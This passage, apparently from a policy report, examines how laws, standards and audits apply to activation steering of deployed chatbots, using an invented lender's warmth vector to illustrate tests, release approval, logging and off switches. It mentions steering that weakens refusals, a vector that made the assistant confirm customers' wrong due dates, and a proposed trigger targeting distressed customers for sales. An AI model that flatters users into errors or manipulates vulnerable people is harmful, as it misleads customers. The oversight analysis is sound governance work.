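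Before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version, a developer must publish a transparency report. The requirement doesn't mention steering, so whether a new vector makes a version "substantially modified" is open to interpretation. A vector that weakened refusals of requests about biological weapons would be much more likely to count than one that changed the tone. The developer must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

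California's SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. A developer that used steering as a safeguard against catastrophic risk could therefore keep the steering vector secret, but would find it harder to justify hiding the safeguard's existence. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require an independent audit.

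New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers large frontier developers. Like the California law, the amended Act focuses on published safety frameworks and serious incidents. It requires developers to report these incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the Act, but the Act doesn't regulate the tone of a lender's chatbot.

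Two California bills from 2025 concern who audits or certifies AI systems. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, rules for their conduct, and a way to report misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models, and its early version offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Neither was specific to steering. Before planning an audit, a developer should check the current text and status of both bills and of Illinois's SB 315, particularly for any duty to hire an outside auditor.

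An external auditor working under the White House accord could examine steering if the company agreed to include it. The accord is voluntary, so its signatories can't be fined merely for breaking it. But if a company advertised its independent audits and kept a steering system from its auditor, the FTC could argue that the advertising was deceptive.

### Management standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits and correct problems. It also lists controls, such as event logs and information for users, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. The lender could use the intervention record, purpose review and test reports as evidence of compliance.

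An outside body can certify an organisation against the standard. The certificate covers the management system, so it doesn't show that a particular vector is safe. The lender could be certified and still have an assistant that confirms wrong dates, if its procedures were sound but its tests missed the fault. The certificate also doesn't create a legal presumption that the lender complies with the AI Act, because only harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal do that.

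The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is free and voluntary, and has no official certificate. It has four functions, which the lender would apply to the warmth vector by naming an owner (govern), describing the purpose and the customers affected (map), running the paired tests (measure), and lowering the vector's strength or switching it off if it failed them (manage). The guidance is sensible, but a company can claim to follow it after doing very little, and no one is required to check.

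### The instruments compared

In the table, steering counts as covered by implication if a text's general wording can apply to it in some circumstances. This is an interpretation of the texts, not a ruling by any authority.

| Instrument | Is steering reached? | What a company must record or disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | By implication, when a developer steers its own model; almost never for a modifier under the one-third criterion | Technical documentation and information for businesses that build on the model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
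| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | By implication, when steering reduces or affects a systemic risk | All safety mitigations and their limits, the model specification and the system prompt | The AI Office, with some access for outside evaluators |
| AI Act: Article 50 | Not at all; the duties are the same for a steered and an unsteered chatbot | That the user is dealing with AI, and a machine-readable mark on generated text | Mostly national authorities |
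| AI Act: high-risk systems | By implication, when steering affects compliance or the intended purpose | Technical documentation, logs, and a new assessment after a substantial modification | Often the provider itself, then national authorities |
| EU consumer law | By implication, when silence misleads a customer's decision | Material information about the offer | National consumer authorities and courts |
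| FTC Act, section 5 | By implication, when steering makes a claim misleading or causes unfair harm | No fixed record; claims must not mislead | The FTC, usually after the event |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | By implication, for frontier developers and catastrophic risks | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | State authorities |
| Illinois SB 315; California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
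| White House accord | By implication, if the audit includes it | Whatever the company and auditor agree | The company's chosen auditor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | By implication, within the certified organisation | Risk and impact assessments, controls and internal audits | A certification body, if the company wants a certificate |
| NIST framework | By implication | Voluntary records of risks, tests and responses | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

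### Whether steering needs its own rules

One argument for relying on general duties is that a wrong due date does a customer the same harm whatever technique caused it. Developers could also easily avoid a statute about steering by building the steering vector into the model's weights, and they might be using another technique by the time a legislature agreed on a definition.

General wording has also worked reasonably well. The Commission's inspection rules require access to a model's running state without using the word "steering", and FTC law from the 1980s can cover a false promise about a chatbot's settings. Because so few uses of steering in commercial products have been confirmed, legislators could reasonably wait for evidence of harm before adding more rules.

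The main objection to these duties is that they leave a large gap. The laws on frontier models apply to a few very large developers and the high-risk rules apply to listed uses, so the lender falls outside both. It must tell customers that they are talking to AI and must not deceive them, but nothing in the table clearly requires it to record which vector produced an answer. Without that record, the ban on deception is of limited use, because the steering leaves no trace and the customers it deceives can't notice it.

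A narrow rule on records would close more of this gap than a statute on steering. It would write the effect-based duty to keep records into law and list steering, prompts and weight edits as examples, so that engineers couldn't claim they didn't know the duty covered steering.

The EU might be able to make two improvements without new legislation. The code of practice could call for the system prompt "and any other intervention applied while the model runs". The European Commission could add a behavioural criterion to its one-third guideline, so that someone who deliberately removed the safeguards of a model with systemic risk could become its provider however much compute they used. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology develops, and expects that its approach to those who modify models may change.

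A behavioural criterion would be harder to apply than one based on compute. The Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check, and a company can estimate compute before modifying a model, whereas safety tests are expensive and their results can be disputed. If the criterion applied only to deliberate removal of safeguards from the most advanced models, most modifiers, including the lender, would not have to run those tests to find out whether they had become providers.

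## Approval, monitoring and repeat audits

No current law clearly requires the lender to audit its warmth vector. If it chooses to, a single audit before launch won't be enough, because an engineer can later double the steering strength in seconds by editing one number in the serving settings, and the earlier tests don't cover the new strength.

### Why audit results go out of date

A vector may also behave differently in the next model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares separately trained networks of the same design and finds that they can store the same information along different directions. A vector from one network may therefore work only partly in another, or have the opposite effect. The paper's remedy is to measure the rotation between the two models' activations and apply it to the vector. Its experiments used a two-layer network and a model with 70 million parameters, so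 its claim about large models is an extrapolation.

An update to the same model is a milder case. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports moving vectors for mathematical reasoning between related models, such as a base model and its chat version. In most cases the vectors kept a meaningful part of their benefit. The lender's vector would therefore probably still add some warmth after an update. Because the replies would sound as they did before, the lender could easily overlook the need to check whether the side effects had changed.

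Adding a second vector can also change how strongly the first one steers the model. If two vectors, u and v, have length one and equal strength, the total push along u is 1 + cos(u, v) times the intended push. In *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46 at one layer, so using both would push the model towards casualness 1.46 times as hard as intended. The vectors for concise and expert replies had a cosine of −0.45, so using both would leave only 0.55 of the intended push towards conciseness.

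Results from combining steering vectors are mixed. When researchers applied two vectors at once in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, the intended traits became at least 15% weaker with every combination method tested, and one trait often dominated the other. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) shows examples of successful combinations, including one of three vectors, but notes that reliable results for single vectors are not evidence of how several behave together. The number of possible settings also grows quickly as vectors are added. With three vectors, each at zero or one of two strengths, there are 3³ = 27 settings, and 20 of them combine two or more vectors.

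### Planning for changes

A full audit after every small change would be too expensive, and engineers would be tempted to stop reporting changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI Enabled Device* (2024), considers the plans particularly useful for devices that evolve over time.

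The lender could agree on a similar plan with its auditor, but the auditor's authority would come only from a contract, whereas a device manufacturer answers to a regulator. The division below is a proposal.

| Change | What the lender must do |
|---|---|
| Strength set to zero, or to another value the auditor has approved | Log it and check the notice |
| Small edit to the prompt that doesn't concern tone, advice or refusals | Rerun a short set of agreed tests |
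| Strength the auditor hasn't approved | Repeat audit |
| New vector, layer or token position | Repeat audit |
| New model release, further fine-tuning or compressed weights | Repeat audit |
| Second vector, or a prompt that also changes tone | Repeat audit of the combination |
| New detector, threshold, purpose or customer group | New purpose review, then repeat audit |
| New language, or new powers such as changing payment dates | Repeat audit of the affected tests |
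| Serious incident, or a pattern of complaints that the tests missed | Repeat audit of that area |
| Twelve months without any of these | Repeat audit |

The first row covers only the exact values the auditor has approved, not the range between them.

### New York's experience with yearly audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires yearly audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

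In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so other parts of the labour market may differ.

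These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. Two companies could use identical software and reach different answers because one gives the software's score more weight. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

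Some employers also seem to have paid for an audit and kept it private. Several auditors described clients who did this. The law sets no limit on bias, but a published report could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawyer might consider the fine for not publishing the smaller risk. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation. The published reports divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group, and a result below 0.8 is a rule-of-thumb sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 results fell below 0.8. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that employers published selectively.

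The published audits also have defects. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. Many lacked data on candidates' race or sex, which can hide a problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 women had not stated their sex and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for women would be 42 in 120 and the ratio 0.70. Some employers and auditors also overwrote earlier audits by posting new ones at the same web address, and the city kept no public collection.

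The city enforced the law weakly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years, which DLA Piper summarises in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the agency.

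The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more money and staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The agency has also proposed rules for AI chatbots. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. It is too early to know whether any of this has increased compliance.

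The law concerns hiring statistics, so its results don't apply directly to steering. The same problem of scope arises, though, because under the effect-based duty proposed earlier, the lender itself would decide which changes are too trivial for a full intervention record. An auditor should therefore be able to check a random sample of the one-line entries and require a full record where the lender judged wrongly.

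### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 requires auditors to have no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but it leaves much about independence undefined. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits. Some only prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, and others also advised on how to fix the problems. Many had audited companies they already knew. In a few early audits, employers used their own staff and argued that another department counted as independent.

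The interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered. Two thought that payment for the audit could itself threaten independence, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Another said that close work with clients improved their data and so led to better audits. That may well be true, but an auditor who helped design the lender's tests would be judging their own work, so it is safer to let one firm advise and another audit. Two interviewees also said that advice paid better than audits, so a firm that sells both has a reason to keep its audit clients happy.

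An independent auditor can do little without data. Auditors of the hiring tools depended on vendors for it, and some vendors resisted or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave excellent results. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women.

Groves and colleagues recommend professional standards for auditors, a body to oversee them and a central store of audits. None of these yet exists for steering, so the lender will have to choose and pay its own auditor. It can reduce this conflict of interest by agreeing a fixed fee before the tests, publishing that fee, and appointing the auditor for three years with no right to dismiss them over a finding. It would be better for lenders to pay into a common fund and for a regulator to assign the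 auditors. These payment rules are inferences from the incentives, and the New York studies didn't test them.

### The decision to release

Three people at the lender should sign the release. The lead engineer confirms that the live settings match the intervention record, and the head of customer support, who owns the intervention, accepts responsibility for it. The third is a compliance officer whose pay doesn't depend on loan sales and who can veto the release. Only the board can overrule a veto, and it must do so in writing and send the auditor a copy. Marketing can give its opinion but doesn't sign. The auditor doesn't sign either, because the next audit has to examine this decision.

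Some results should block release automatically. In New York, city guidance says that employers don't have to act on what a bias audit finds, as the National Law Review notes in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer can publish a bad result and carry on using the tool, at least as far as Local Law 144 is concerned. The lender should set a stricter rule, under which it can't launch if:

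- the vector misses any pass criterion that the lender set before the tests;
- the possible rise in wrong answers, unsafe answers or false refusals exceeds the limit in any customer group;
- the hashes or settings on the live servers differ from those in the test report;
- the off switch fails.

The written audit opinion needs as much care as the tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two opinions with the same conclusion can therefore rest on different work. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors judge a system against written criteria, which for New York's Local Law 144 cover governance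 and risk assessment as well as the bias statistics.

An opinion on the lender's assistant could read as follows. (The opinion, and all the lender's other details in this section, are invented.)

> We examined vector 5d08…71ac at strengths 0.25 and 0.5 in release 2.1 of the model. We could read and change the model's activations on a test server. At strength 0.25 the assistant met every limit the lender had set in advance, but at 0.5 it did not. We tested English text chats only, and had too few customers over 75 to judge their results separately. We have not yet compared the test server with the live service, but will do so without notice within a month of launch. The lender paid us a fixed fee, agreed before the tests. This opinion lapses on 30 June 2027, or as soon as the lender makes a change that requires a repeat audit.

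### After launch

A log of the settings is enough for steering that applies to every reply. Conditional steering needs a log entry each time the detector fires, with the time, the detector's score, the threshold, the strength and the version of the intervention record. The detector also needs regular checks for false positives and false negatives.

Marketing's distress trigger shows how much work this involves. Suppose 4,000 of the lender's 40,000 monthly customers are worried about money, and the detector flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It then flags 3,600 worried customers and 1,800 others, so a third of its flags are wrong even though its false-positive rate is only 5%. An auditor should ask for both figures. Reviewers can estimate the share of wrong flags to within about 5 percentage points by reading 400 randomly chosen flagged chats. The 400 worried customers the detector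 missed are harder to find because they are among 34,600 unflagged customers, and a random sample of 400 would include only about five of them. Reviewers can find more by reading extra chats that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

Such a log also identifies people with money problems, so the lender should delete it as soon as possible. The lender could erase scores and flags after 30 days, except for chats under complaint, and keep only monthly totals. Deleting an entry would break the chain in a tamper-evident log, but the lender can avoid this by storing sensitive entries elsewhere and putting only their hashes in the chain. Because an entry such as "worried" is easy to guess, the software should add a long random number to it before computing the hash. Once the lender deletes the entry and the number, the chain remains intact and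 nobody can recover the flag.

People need an easy way to complain, through a form where they only have to say what went wrong. Staff can then look up the settings and rerun the message with steering off. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to the city under Local Law 144 when they published their study, and the Comptroller's test calls suggest that a lack of complaints can mean the complaint system is broken. The lender's auditor should submit a few test complaints every quarter and track what happens to them.

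Support staff on duty should be able to switch the steering off without asking permission, and the engineers should rehearse this every month. Setting the strength to zero may not fully reset a conversation in progress, because the software usually saves time by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens, and those computed under steering will still influence later replies. The off switch should clear these results, and it should also start a new chat if a fault has already led to the customer receiving false information.

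The lender must also decide in advance what counts as an incident. A reasonable definition would include any steered reply that costs a customer money, any use of unapproved settings, and any failure of the off switch. The owner would tell the auditor within 72 hours, the period New York's RAISE Act gives frontier developers. The lender would also contact the affected customers, refund late fees caused by the assistant's mistakes, and inform the vendor or host if their software was at fault.

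### The lender's decision

The first vector made the assistant agree with wrong due dates, so the engineers rebuilt it with examples of warm replies that correct a mistake. They tested the rebuilt vector at strengths 0.5 and 0.25 on new messages, 2,500 from customers in arrears and 2,500 from others. The last two rows give 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Test | Limit | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.25 |
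|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rise in warmth | At least 0.5 points | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Replies that became colder | At most 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Unfinished replies | None | None | None |
| Lead over the best prompt in long chats | Above zero | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Change in error rate, customers in arrears | Below 1 | 0.4 to 2.0 | −0.5 to 0.8 |
| Change in error rate, other customers | Below 1 | −0.4 to 0.8 | −0.5 to 0.6 |

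The compliance officer vetoes a steering strength of 0.5. In the sample, 70 answers to customers in arrears became wrong at that strength and 40 became right, which raised the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. The true increase could be as high as 2 points. At strength 0.25, 34 answers became wrong and 30 became right, and the vector also passes the rest of the test battery.

The lender then ran its randomised study at strength 0.25, with 1,090 customers in arrears in each group. In the group without steering, 220 customers took out a loan, compared with 230 in the group with steering. The difference is 0.9 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.5 to 4.3, so the study can't rule out a harmful effect on borrowing.

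The three signatories approve the vector at strength 0.25 until 30 June 2027, provided that human staff make any loan offer to a customer in arrears and the lender refunds late fees caused by a wrong answer. The decision is close, and a stricter officer could reasonably have refused. At the top of the error interval, customers in arrears would get nearly 50 extra wrong answers a month, and the vector makes replies in long chats only slightly warmer than a good prompt does. The signatories approve it because the best estimate of the harm is close to zero and any customer can choose plain replies. If the vector no longer produces warmer replies than the prompt after the next model release, the lender should drop it and use the prompt.

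They refuse the distress trigger. The outside body advised against it because a third of the flags would be wrong and the people flagged correctly would be those least able to resist a sales offer. The lender was also unwilling to show customers an honest notice about it. Customers worried about money will instead see the link to a free debt adviser that the assistant shows everyone.
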